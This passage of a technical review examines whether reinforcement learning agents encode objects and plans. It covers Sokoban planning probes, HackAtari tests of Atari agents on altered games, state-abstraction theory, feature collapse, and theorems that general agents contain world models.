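where g is the memory at a square and w is the vector that the probe uses to recognise a particular answer. They added the vector for "never" along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level the long way.

In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of cases when the two routes were for the agent and in 80.6% when they were for a box. Random vectors of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively. In the first layer, the success rate for boxes was only 56.2%. The levels were simple and made for the purpose, and the 200 of each type were rotations and reflections of 25 designs. Within these limits, the result is strong evidence of use, because the agent followed a different route to the end rather than making just one odd move.

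The decoded plans also became steadily more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave the network 15 extra passes before the first move. In individual examples, paths seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met. Sometimes a path ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard planning method.

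### Later work on Sokoban agents

At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied their own DRC network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The network has only 1.29 million weights. Its input is a 10 by 10 pixel image in which each pixel represents one square of the board and its colour shows what the square contains. Boxes are brown, so finding one takes little more than recognising that colour.

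Their probes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also tested interventions at many points in ordinary hard levels, where these worked less reliably than on the purpose-built levels. Attempts to change a box's direction succeeded in 49.3% of cases on average, or 82.5% if a case counted as a success when any alternative direction that didn't lead to an obvious dead end worked. Attempts to change the agent's own direction mostly failed, with success rates of 7.1% and 20.7% by the same two measures.

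The agent also tended to walk in circles early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles, the decoded plan improved about 60% faster per step than at comparable moments. When the researchers forced the agent to wait six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The simplest explanation is that the agent had learned to stall until its plan was good enough.

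In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) inspected the network's 96 memory channels by hand instead of using probes. They found 59 that mark future paths, most of them for one direction of movement. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%. Direct edits to the path channels redirected the agent in 88.1% of cases. The group argues that the earlier probes were less effective because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

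The weights between these channels show how the plan grows. An active "push right" channel at one square activates the same channel at the next square to the right, where the box would end up. Other weights extend paths backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and cancel it. Where two directions are active at the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active. So the network contains part of a model of how boxes move, even though it was trained to predict only returns.

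The later analysis found competing paths in the network and a mechanism that chooses between them. The 2024 paper, which studied the same network, had concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search by comparing several plans. The mechanism is cruder than a textbook algorithm because the activations don't measure a path's length or total reward. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect first. The main findings held in four other networks from separate training runs.

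In October 2026, Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* gave a team of AI research agents the trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans. The agents had no internet access. Du and Chung had divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 parts, and the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. They did best on the probing results, did less well on the interventions, and missed the bidirectional planning. This is weak evidence as a replication because the language models may have learned of the 2025 paper in training and Chung worked on both studies.

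### What separates these agents from the Atari players

These agents are counterexamples to the 2019 claim if it means that model-free training can't produce features that encode objects or other high-level state. They don't show how often it does, because the researchers chose agents in which they had some reason to expect a result, and DRC agents already behaved like planners. The weaker claim that small networks without memory tend to encode little readable state when trained on a single game could still be true, since none of the three main experiments tested such an agent.

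| Agent | Input | Training situations | Memory between steps | Where the researchers looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari players of 2019 | Screen image | One game per agent | None | Last layer before the heads (256 numbers) |
| Maze agent | Image of the maze | 100,000 mazes | None | A middle layer (32,768 numbers) |
| Blind navigators | Own position and heading, target | 483 indoor scenes | LSTM | The whole memory (3,072 numbers) |
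| Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues | Symbols for each square | 900,000 levels | ConvLSTM | The memory of each of three layers (2,048 numbers each) |

The choice of layer could explain much of the contrast between the maze and Atari results. The cheese channels are in the middle of the maze network, where activity still has the layout of the image, while the Atari probes tested only the last layer. In a preliminary experiment, Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet without memory on Sokoban and probed every block. The plan for the boxes became easier to decode up to about the tenth block, and the plan for the agent's own steps up to about the sixteenth, after which each became harder to decode. This may be because blocks near the output only have to select the next move, which doesn't require a detailed plan.

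Variety in training probably matters too, as some theoretical work suggests. Wijmans and colleagues trained one blind agent in a single building with fixed coordinates. It memorised the shortest routes and did not learn to follow walls. It succeeded every time in that building but never in a new one. This agent had the same kind of network and algorithm as before, so the difference came from the training situations. An Atari agent is closer to this case, because the court in Pong and the wall in Breakout are the same in every game.

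The maze agent and the Sokoban ResNet encode objects without memory, though memory does help with some tasks. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared Sokoban agents with and without memory while keeping computation per move roughly equal. Agents with memory performed better and needed only two to four layers, while those without it still benefited from more layers, up to 16 in the largest networks. The researchers also probed two of the agents with memory for their future moves. A four-layer agent had the more complete plan at first, but a two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, apparently because memory let it spread its computation over several moves instead of doing it all at once, as a deeper network does.

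Network size is a less likely explanation, because the DRC network of Taufeeque and colleagues is small by modern standards, and the encoders that beat the PPO agents on the Atari probes had the same base design as those agents.

The studies also differed in the kinds of variable they tested for. The Atari labels included scores and clocks, while the later researchers looked for the cheese, the layout of a building and the paths of the boxes, all of which matter for success. An agent may not encode even a variable of this kind if it has an easier way to succeed. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated their map experiment with agents that had a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of maps in the agents' memory, although these agents received all the information the blind ones did, and more. They suspect that sight made simpler strategies possible. A Pong agent that has found an unreturnable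 shot may likewise be able to win without encoding such variables.

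## If an agent encodes the objects, why can it still fail when the game changes?

The maze and Sokoban agents acted on what their networks encoded, but a policy doesn't have to use everything its features contain. When two things on the screen carry the same information, a policy can rely on either, and its score won't show which until someone changes the game so that they no longer match.

### The shortcut in Pong

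In Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%, according to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The researchers noticed this because they could read the decisions of the agents they had built, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents). A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours, instead of an image. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations such as distances and speeds, and a small neural network learns from reward to choose actions based on them. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree.

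For Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball, possibly because the ball flickers on the screen and the opponent's paddle is a more reliable guide. When the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects, the resulting agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

PPO and DQN agents that learned from pixels had the same weakness, and hiding the opponent cut their scores to about the level of random play. Their importance maps did not reveal the problem, because the ball can matter to a decision without guiding the agent's paddle. The ball might affect when the agent moves, while the opponent's paddle determines where it goes.

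Hiding the opponent also makes every frame look unfamiliar, so some of the drop could come from disturbed features. Holding the opponent still is a cleaner test, because both paddles remain visible in places where they often appear. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) did this with an opponent that stopped moving after each of its shots. PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 in that game and −12.6 in the altered one. PPO agents trained on the altered game averaged 18.1 in it, so the same kind of network can learn to return the ball from pixels when the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball.

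### Editing a game while it runs

The HackAtari software makes such changes by overwriting values in the console's memory during play, because the Atari games' code is proprietary. It is based on the same idea as AtariARI, which reads that memory to label frames for probes.

In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 to each turns them all black. Pong is harder to change. It stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. To hold the opponent still while the ball is heading for the agent, HackAtari keeps writing the paddle's old height into cell 21.

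In May 2025, Blüml and colleagues used HackAtari to test agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. Earlier researchers had mostly made games harder, so when an agent failed, it was unclear whether it had learned the wrong thing or the new game was too difficult. Most of the new variations were meant to be easier or no harder than the originals. They include Freeway with stationary cars, Kangaroo without monkeys and falling coconuts, and Space Invaders with the shields moved by one or three pixels.

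The agents that learned from pixels were DQN, three of its descendants (C51, i-DQN and M-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel. The group also tested several object-centric agents, whose input picks out the objects. Most agents trained for 200 million frames, but those that saw images with everything except the objects masked out trained for only 40 million. Each agent learned a single game from scratch, so the results may not apply to the general-purpose models of 2026, which train on far more varied data.

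### How far the scores fell

The table gives some of the raw scores before and after a change. Each is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

| Game and change | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 19 → −18 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
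| Freeway: all cars stopped at the edge | 27 → 6 | 32 → 34 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 96 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all bricks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 259 → 103 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

Averaged over all the games, every type of agent did significantly worse after the changes. SCoBots lost the least, about 20%. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people were also tested on, but its average on the altered games was still above the level of expert human players because its scores in some games were so high to begin with. The expert level comes from people playing the original games, so it doesn't show how well an expert would do on the altered ones.

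Blüml and colleagues infer from the results for SCoBots and IMPALA that an agent's architecture matters more than its algorithm. IMPALA is poor evidence for this because it differs from the other agents in both architecture and algorithm, and elsewhere in the paper the group attributes its robustness to how it was trained. The paper is also inconsistent about PPO, which used the standard Atari network according to the main text but an encoder like IMPALA's according to an appendix. If the appendix is right, the encoder is unlikely to explain the difference between PPO and IMPALA.

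How much performance drops depends heavily on which changes are tested. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) tested PPO agents on HackAtari variations of ten games and found that the performance of those trained on pixels fell by only 7%. The study also used shorter training and measured the drop differently, which may have contributed to the smaller figure.

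In the most recent replication, *JAXtari* (2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rebuilt Atari games from scratch so that changing them no longer requires editing memory. On 15 of these games, PPO agents trained on pixels mostly scored lower after a change, including changes that simplified the game. The replication isn't fully independent, because several of the researchers also worked on the 2025 study. Delfosse and colleagues also warn that some changes alter a game's objective, difficulty or best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous.

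In Kangaroo, for example, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but agents often learn to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points. Removing the monkeys removes that source of points. In the 2024 tests, even a PPO agent trained on the version without monkeys and coconuts scored 0, presumably because it never found another source of reward. A drop in score from 13,525 to 0 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the network encoded the monkeys, the ladders or the baby.

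The Freeway results are also hard to explain as a failure to encode cars. PPO did badly when all the cars stopped and better than usual when they stopped at the edge, whereas IMPALA did the opposite. An agent that has learned to wait until a car passes could stand in front of a parked car forever, even if it encodes the car's position perfectly. This would produce a score of 0, though nobody has shown that this happened.

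### Can people adapt more easily?

To check that the changes simplified the games, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online (134, according to another passage of the paper). Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. None was a professional player.

In 11 of the 15 games, people did much better on average after the change, and in two more they did noticeably better. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for a robbery. They fell more in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change is a new maze, though less than any agent's did. The agents' scores dropped in most of the games, often to about the level of random play.

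This is good evidence that most of the changes didn't make the games harder for people, but it has two weaknesses as a comparison between people and agents. First, the researchers picked variations on which most agents had already done worse and on which they expected people to do as well or better, so the contrast is larger than it would be for a random selection. Second, people always played the altered version last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning during the test, while the agents' weights were frozen.

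People can also maintain their score on a simplified game without having mastered the original. In the smaller sample of the 2024 study, people scored poorly in both versions of Pong, averaging −13.7 in the ordinary game and −12.2 against the opponent that stopped moving. The PPO agents did about as well in the altered game, scoring −12.6.

### Agents that receive the objects directly

If agents failed mainly because they couldn't find the objects in the pixels, giving them the objects should fix the problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tests this by comparing PPO agents given different inputs. One received the objects' coordinates as numbers, another received images with the background blacked out but the ball and paddles visible as usual, and a third received ordinary greyscale frames.

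| Input to the PPO agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent still | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 21 | −4 | Not reported |
| Frames with only the objects visible | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Coordinates of the objects | 21 | −21 | −21 |

The agent that received the ball's exact position at every step lost by the largest possible margin. Its input contained the information it needed, and it had no image to misread, so the simplest explanation is that it had learned to rely on the opponent's coordinates.

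The agent with masked images could have used the same shortcut, since it could see the opponent's paddle in training, but apparently it didn't. The researchers suggest that a convolutional network gives more weight to things close together, and the ball is next to the agent's paddle when it bounces. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent with ordinary frames also had a convolutional network. Somehow the background must have made the shortcut easier to use, or the ball harder to use.

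Masking helped most when the change was visual. In the 2025 HackAtari tests, an agent that saw only white boxes in place of objects scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the player turned red, while ordinary PPO's score fell from 99 to −1. In Freeway, the same kind of agent's score fell from 33 to 0 when the cars stopped. Removing irrelevant pixels protects an agent from colour changes, but it doesn't teach the agent how to respond when cars stop moving.

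Even an agent that relies on the right object may have learned the right response only for certain places on the screen. Derstroff and colleagues gave two kinds of network exact object positions, measured from a corner of the screen. On the HackAtari variations, a transformer (a network that can compare every object with every other) lost 30% of its score, and a simpler network lost 62%. The researchers then measured each position from an anchor, which in most games was the player's own character:

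Δp_i = p_i − p_anchor

A ball 20 pixels above the paddle now has the same coordinates wherever the paddle is, so the network doesn't have to relearn the response for every height. With this input, the losses shrank to 4% and 7%. The Schema Network's rules had the same advantage because they referred to relative positions.

The anchor has to be well chosen. In a game of tag, agents caught the target about 22 times per game when the anchor was the agent itself, but only about once when it was an irrelevant moving object. The researchers chose the anchor by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would discover relative positions by itself.

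The same study also shifted the whole picture slightly without changing the game. Agents trained on pixels lost 88% of their score. The agents given coordinates measured from the corner lost about half of theirs, even though they received no pixels. Such a loss can come from how a policy uses positions, so the pixel agents' drop doesn't show that their encoders lost track of the objects.

### Partial reliance

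An object can also have only a weak influence on an agent. In the platform game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to reach a coin, normally at the far end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that often ran past the coin to the end of the level when the researchers put the coin elsewhere. To test whether the agents ignored the coin completely, the researchers measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. The trained agents reached the real coin more often than that, so it had some influence on them. The maze agent was similar, since it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. When more of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents missed it less often.

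Someone looking only at the transfer score would count such an agent as a failure. The comparison with the invisible coin is a simple way to detect partial reliance, but the HackAtari tests included no similar comparison.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An agent may fail in an altered game because its features never encoded the relevant object. It may also encode the object but have a policy that doesn't use that information or responds to it wrongly. Or the altered image may disrupt features that work well on ordinary frames.

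In Pong, a probe for the ball's height could help separate these explanations. A probe trained on ordinary play could succeed by relying on the opponent's height, just as the agent did, so it should be trained on frames from the game with the still opponent, using the original agent's frozen encoder. If it succeeds on frames where the ball and both paddles are at different heights, the features contain the ball's position and the fault lies in how the policy uses them, though a failure would be less conclusive. After a success, patching in activity from a frame with the ball elsewhere would show whether the encoded position affects the agent's moves.

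To study a change of colour, researchers should train the probe on ordinary frames and test it on recoloured ones. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the new colours disturbed the agent's features. Gamrian and Goldberg nearly showed this in Breakout, where they restored the agent's score by redrawing the altered frames in the original style.

Witty and colleagues took a different approach with Amidar. They changed how the enemies moved, froze the agent's encoder (its convolutional layers) and retrained the remaining layers for 25 million steps, reasoning that useful features should let the agent learn a new policy. Such a test needs a random encoder for comparison, because Norton's agents learned to play Pong and Breakout with random encoders.

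Two studies outside Atari used versions of these tests and reached different conclusions. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) froze the early layers of trained agents and retrained the later ones on a narrow set of situations. Agents whose original training was more varied still generalised better, so the paper attributes the difference mainly to the features they had learned.

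*Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (2023) describes agents that failed even though their features were good enough to solve the task. In a simple game where the player has to jump over an obstacle, the best policy is to jump when the obstacle is exactly 14 pixels away. Regression on the pretrained features recovered this distance accurately enough to solve every test version perfectly, but training a new policy on the frozen features did not work well. So when retraining the later layers fails, the encoder may still have the information, and a probe is needed to check.

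Nobody seems to have combined probing, patching and retraining on the agents that failed the HackAtari tests. He et al. probed DQN agents in Pong and could partly predict where the ball would land, but the prediction may have relied on the position of the agent's own paddle. It is therefore still unknown whether pixel agents fail because the encoder discards the ball's position or because the policy ignores it.

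## Does reward alone give a network a reason to keep the whole state?

An encoder can discard part of the state without reducing the agent's reward. How much it can discard depends on what the rest of the network has to compute, and in a simple game an agent may need very little of the state.

### Rules for grouping states

If two screens produce the same features, the rest of the network can't tell them apart, so an encoder in effect sorts states into groups. Theorists call a sorting rule of this kind a state abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier rules into one framework with five types. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task such as a game.)

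The table lists four of the five, starting with the one that keeps the least. Here π*(s) is the best action in state s, and Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards.

| What states in a group have in common | Condition for grouping s₁ and s₂ |
|---|---|
| The best action | π*(s₁) = π*(s₂) |
| The best action and its value | The same, and max_a Q*(s₁, a) = max_a Q*(s₂, a) |
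| The value of every action | Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every a |
| Rewards and dynamics | r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a) and P(C \| s₁, a) = P(C \| s₂, a) for every a and every group C |

The condition on rewards and dynamics is called bisimulation, and the DBC method approximates it with distances. The table omits one type, which requires equal action values under every policy. This type keeps at least as much information as the rule based on the best policy's action values.

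Each rule in the table keeps at least as much as the one above it. If two states agree on the value of every action, they also agree on which action is best and what it is worth. It takes slightly more work to show that states with the same rewards and dynamics have the same action values. With one move left in the game, the action values are simply the rewards, so they are equal. With two moves left, the value of an action is

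r(s, a) + γ Σ_C P(C | s, a) V(C)

where V(C) is the best value available from group C with one move left. The one-move case shows that V(C) is the same for every state in C. Every term is then the same for both states, so their action values are equal again. The same reasoning extends to three moves, four moves and so on.

Predicting the next image can require even more information. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) proved that an encoder that keeps enough information to predict rewards and the next observation also keeps enough to predict rewards and dynamics, but the reverse need not hold.

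### A game with eight states

Consider a game that lasts one move. A ball is falling on the left or the right, and the agent must move its paddle to that side. If it does, the ball bounces into a brick worth 1 or 5 points, depending on the brick's colour. Otherwise the agent scores nothing. The background is dark or light and affects nothing. The game ends with an image showing the ball on the same side, the same brick and the same background.

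Three variables with two possible values each make eight states. Each row below covers two states, one with a dark background and one with a light background.

| Ball | Brick pays | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The best action depends only on the ball, so two groups are enough to choose it. The action values also depend on the brick, which makes four groups. Rewards and dynamics require the same four, since the background affects neither. To predict the last image, the encoder needs all eight groups, because the background stays the same and so must also be kept. If the game picked a new background at random for the last image, the current one would not help predict it, and four groups would be enough.

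Suppose researchers probe three agents, one for each number of groups, and every encoder keeps only what it needs. With two groups, the probe is always right about the ball but is at chance on the brick and the background, so its average accuracy is 67%. The average is 83% with four groups and 100% with eight. All three agents play perfectly, so the average over a list of state variables can be low even when the encoder has everything it needs.

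### What a value function adds

PPO and A3C are actor-critic algorithms, which means that they train a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor). In the eight-state game, a perfect player can expect 1 or 5 points depending on the brick, whichever side the ball is on. The value head therefore needs only two groups of states, split by brick. The policy head's two groups are split by the ball's side, so features that kept only the brick would be useless for choosing a move. An encoder that serves both heads must keep both variables and so distinguish four groups.

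In trained networks, the policy and the value function also keep different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO agents that share one encoder between policy and value function with agents that have an encoder for each. The agents played Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. Compared with a shared encoder, the policy's own encoder carried an estimated 96% less information about whether two moments of play were consecutive, and the value function's carried 324% more. The policy's encoder was better than the shared one for working out which action the agent had taken between two moments (up 23%), and the value function's was worse (down 48%).

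The division was incomplete, because both separate encoders carried more information about returns than the shared one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the value objective dominates the training of a shared encoder, its features may become good for predicting returns but poor for improving the policy.

DQN learns action values, so it also needs four groups in the eight-state game. It can't safely use fewer by grouping states only by their best action. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, states that Q-learning, the method DQN is based on, can settle on a worse policy with such groups. For example, an earlier move might decide whether the next brick gives a reward of 1 or 5. If the ball then falls on the left in both cases, both outcomes are in the same group. The agent learns one value for that group, so it can't tell which earlier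 move was better. Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search for a policy directly may still work.

### Why an encoder may keep more than it needs

The group counts are minimums. Garcin and colleagues call a representation optimal if it allows the best possible performance and uses as few distinct feature vectors as possible. Reward training optimizes only performance. If both heads give a feature zero weight, changing that feature doesn't change the loss, so no gradient acts directly to remove it. The feature may still change if it depends on weights that also produce useful features.

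Even before training, an encoder's features contain a good deal of information about the state. In the Atari experiments, linear probes on a random encoder's features predicted state variables much better than always guessing the most common value. State abstraction explains why training on reward need not add the missing variables, but not why the probes recovered less from the PPO features than from random ones. Training must have either removed information or put it in a form that linear probes could not read. The theory doesn't show which happened, because it concerns which states an encoder keeps apart, not how easily a linear probe can recover a variable.

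The Procgen experiment gives some idea of how much unneeded information can remain in a policy's features. A policy that generalises well has little use for knowing which training level the agent is in, but even with its own encoder, the policy's features carried about 80% as much information about the level as the shared features did. Some of this information is unavoidable. If "jump" is the best action more often in one level than in another, features that encode only the best action still carry some information about the level.

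The minimum can fall to a single group if the agent gains nothing from its observations, as in the MuJoCo tasks where agents did as well with pure noise as with images. It also falls to one group if the agent never receives a reward, because every action then appears to be worth zero. In that case, training may change the features.

### Features that collapse without reward

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) studied how a network is affected when its targets keep changing, as they do whenever an agent finds a new reward or revises its value estimates. They tested DQN and several algorithms derived from it, and measured the network's capacity to learn new things in two ways.

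As one measure, the researchers tested learning directly. They took networks saved at different points in training and trained each one to reproduce the outputs of a newly created random network on frames from the agent's own play. They then recorded the error remaining after a fixed number of training steps. In most of the games tested, networks saved later in training had modestly higher error on average.

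The other measure, feature rank, is a property of the features themselves. The researchers ran the network on a sample of n states, typically 5,000, and stacked the feature vectors into a matrix Φ with one row per state. The feature rank is

the number of singular values of Φ/√n that are greater than ε

with ε set to 0.01. Each singular value measures how far the features extend in one direction, so the rank counts the directions that are more than negligible. An encoder that gave the same output for every screen would have a rank of at most 1, and an encoder that always output zeros would have a rank of 0. A low rank means that the network can't learn to treat many states differently by changing only its last layer.

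In Pong, where rewards are frequent, feature rank stayed fairly high. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the rank fell in several agents, most of all in QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a whole distribution of returns. In one training run on a modified Pong with no penalty for losing a point, the features collapsed, and the agent began to learn only after they had recovered. On difficult Atari games, agents with a low rank mostly scored less than half the human average. A high rank did not guarantee a good score, since an agent can fail for many other reasons.

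The collapse follows from how DQN learns. It trains the value of each state towards the reward plus γ times the value of the next state. If the reward is always zero, the target is a slightly reduced version of the network's own prediction, so the predictions shrink towards zero. One way for the network to predict zero is to shrink the features. Lyle and colleagues analysed an idealised network with a very large number of value heads whose weights are random and fixed. Its features change over time as

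Φ_t = exp(−t(I − γP)) Φ₀

where P contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. For a single state that always leads back to itself, this becomes Φ_t = e^{−(1−γ)t} Φ₀, which decays to zero.

The number of heads matters because each head pushes the features towards zero only along the direction of its own weights. Enough heads will cover every direction. This fits the severe collapse in QR-DQN, which has many outputs, all trained to predict zero. Real networks are nonlinear and learn in discrete steps, so the formula is only a guide. Their units can also get stuck outputting zero for every input.

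### InFeR and Montezuma's Revenge

The remedy that Lyle and colleagues propose is called InFeR (Initial Feature Regularization). It adds a few linear heads to the network, ten in the main experiments, and records what they output before training. An auxiliary loss then trains the heads to keep producing a scaled-up version of those outputs:

Σ_i ( g_i(x; θ) − β g_i(x; θ₀) )²

Here g_i is the output of extra head i for the screen x, θ₀ are the weights before training, θ are the current weights, and β is 100. If the features shrink to zero, the heads can no longer match outputs that vary from screen to screen, so the loss rises.

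In Montezuma's Revenge, InFeR greatly improved both Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, and the simpler double DQN. Double DQN earned no reward at any point in training without InFeR, but with it scored higher than ordinary Rainbow during the last 40 million of 200 million frames, even though it explored only by making occasional random moves. These results suggest that some agents fail in this game not only because they explore poorly, which is the usual explanation, but also because their features have become too poor for them to learn from the few rewards they find.

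InFeR improved Rainbow overall across 57 Atari games but slowed learning in some, including Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer narrowed the gap in the games where InFeR had hurt performance, so the extra loss probably uses capacity that a small network needs for the game itself. Lyle and colleagues also gave Rainbow random features alongside its learned ones, without InFeR, and saw no improvement. This suggests that InFeR works by changing how the whole network learns, not just by preserving some random features for the last layer.

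### Can collapse explain the low probe scores?

Feature collapse could explain much of the PPO agents' poor results in the Atari games where they earned no reward. The gap between PPO and random features was largest in Montezuma's Revenge, where Lyle and colleagues also observed collapse. A PPO agent that never finds a reward trains its value head to predict zero everywhere, much as DQN does, and its policy objective does little to counteract this.

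But this is an inference, because Lyle and colleagues did not test PPO. PPO normally has a single value head, which, by the idealised argument, pushes the features towards zero in only one direction. The policy head may add other directions, but the pressure should be weaker than in QR-DQN. Private Eye is also a difficulty for this inference, because PPO's features were far less readable than random ones there, yet Lyle and colleagues concluded that their own agents' failure to make progress in that game did not seem to come from the kind of collapse that InFeR prevents.

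Collapse could also lower a probe's score without erasing the information. A probe that learns by small steps may fail to use features that differ only slightly between states, even if those differences identify the state perfectly. Feature rank can miss them too, because it doesn't count directions below the threshold. Researchers could test for this by measuring the rank of PPO features in these games, then rescaling the features before probing them.

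The explanation is less useful for the games in which PPO earned rewards, where its features were still somewhat worse than random ones. Rainbow's feature rank declined after the first 10 million frames in most Atari games, so a milder loss of rank might contribute to PPO's shortfall in these games too. However, in games with frequent rewards, the rank tended to rise sharply early in training.

### Agents with many goals

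An agent that has to pursue many different goals has more reason to keep the state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. Containing a model here means that someone could work out the environment's transition probabilities, to within a known error, from the agent's choices alone.

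The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal as part of its input and doesn't choose actions at random. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate.

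The model can be extracted by giving the agent a series of bets. Suppose someone wants to know the probability p that a certain action in a certain state leads to state X. They give the agent a goal with two alternatives: take that action 20 times and land in X at most k times, or take it 20 times and land in X more than k times. The agent has to commit to an alternative with its first move. As k increases, the better bet changes from "more than k" to "at most k". If p is 0.35, a perfect agent switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20 = 0.35. More repetitions give a more precise estimate.

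For an agent that handles goals of depth n, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The model must therefore become more accurate as the agent succeeds more often or handles longer goals. With a failure rate of 10% and P = 0.5, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the truth for goals with 51 subgoals and about 0.024 for goals with 1,001. For rare events, the error bound can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, the bound for 51 subgoals is 0.021, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

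The result doesn't extend to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose actions perfectly without its choices providing any information about the transition probabilities.

They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

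### Objections to the theorem

The theorem shows that the agent's policy as a whole contains the information. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. It also doesn't show that a linear probe could find the model in the features, or that any one layer contains it.

For agents with a failure rate below one half, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. It also shows that simpler goals, with only two alternative sequences each, are enough to recover the model from a deterministic agent.

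But Cifuentes points out that, oddly, the extended result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and can then move at random, because taking a long time carries no penalty. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if speed counted, and shows that an agent need not know the underlying world if the goals refer only to what it can observe.

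A broader objection is that setting a goal such as "land in X at most seven times out of 20" comes close to asking for the transition probability outright. It isn't surprising that an agent that bets well on such questions must know that probability. The theorem is less informative about agents that are competent at the kinds of goals people usually set.

This doesn't apply to the Atari agents, because each has a single goal and can ignore whatever doesn't affect that goal. The eight-state game shows how more goals would change this. Suppose the agent also has a button that switches the background, and its goal is sometimes to finish with a dark screen. It now has to know the current background to decide whether to press the button. If it must also choose the right side for the paddle and predict the points, it has to distinguish all eight groups, even without being trained to predict images.

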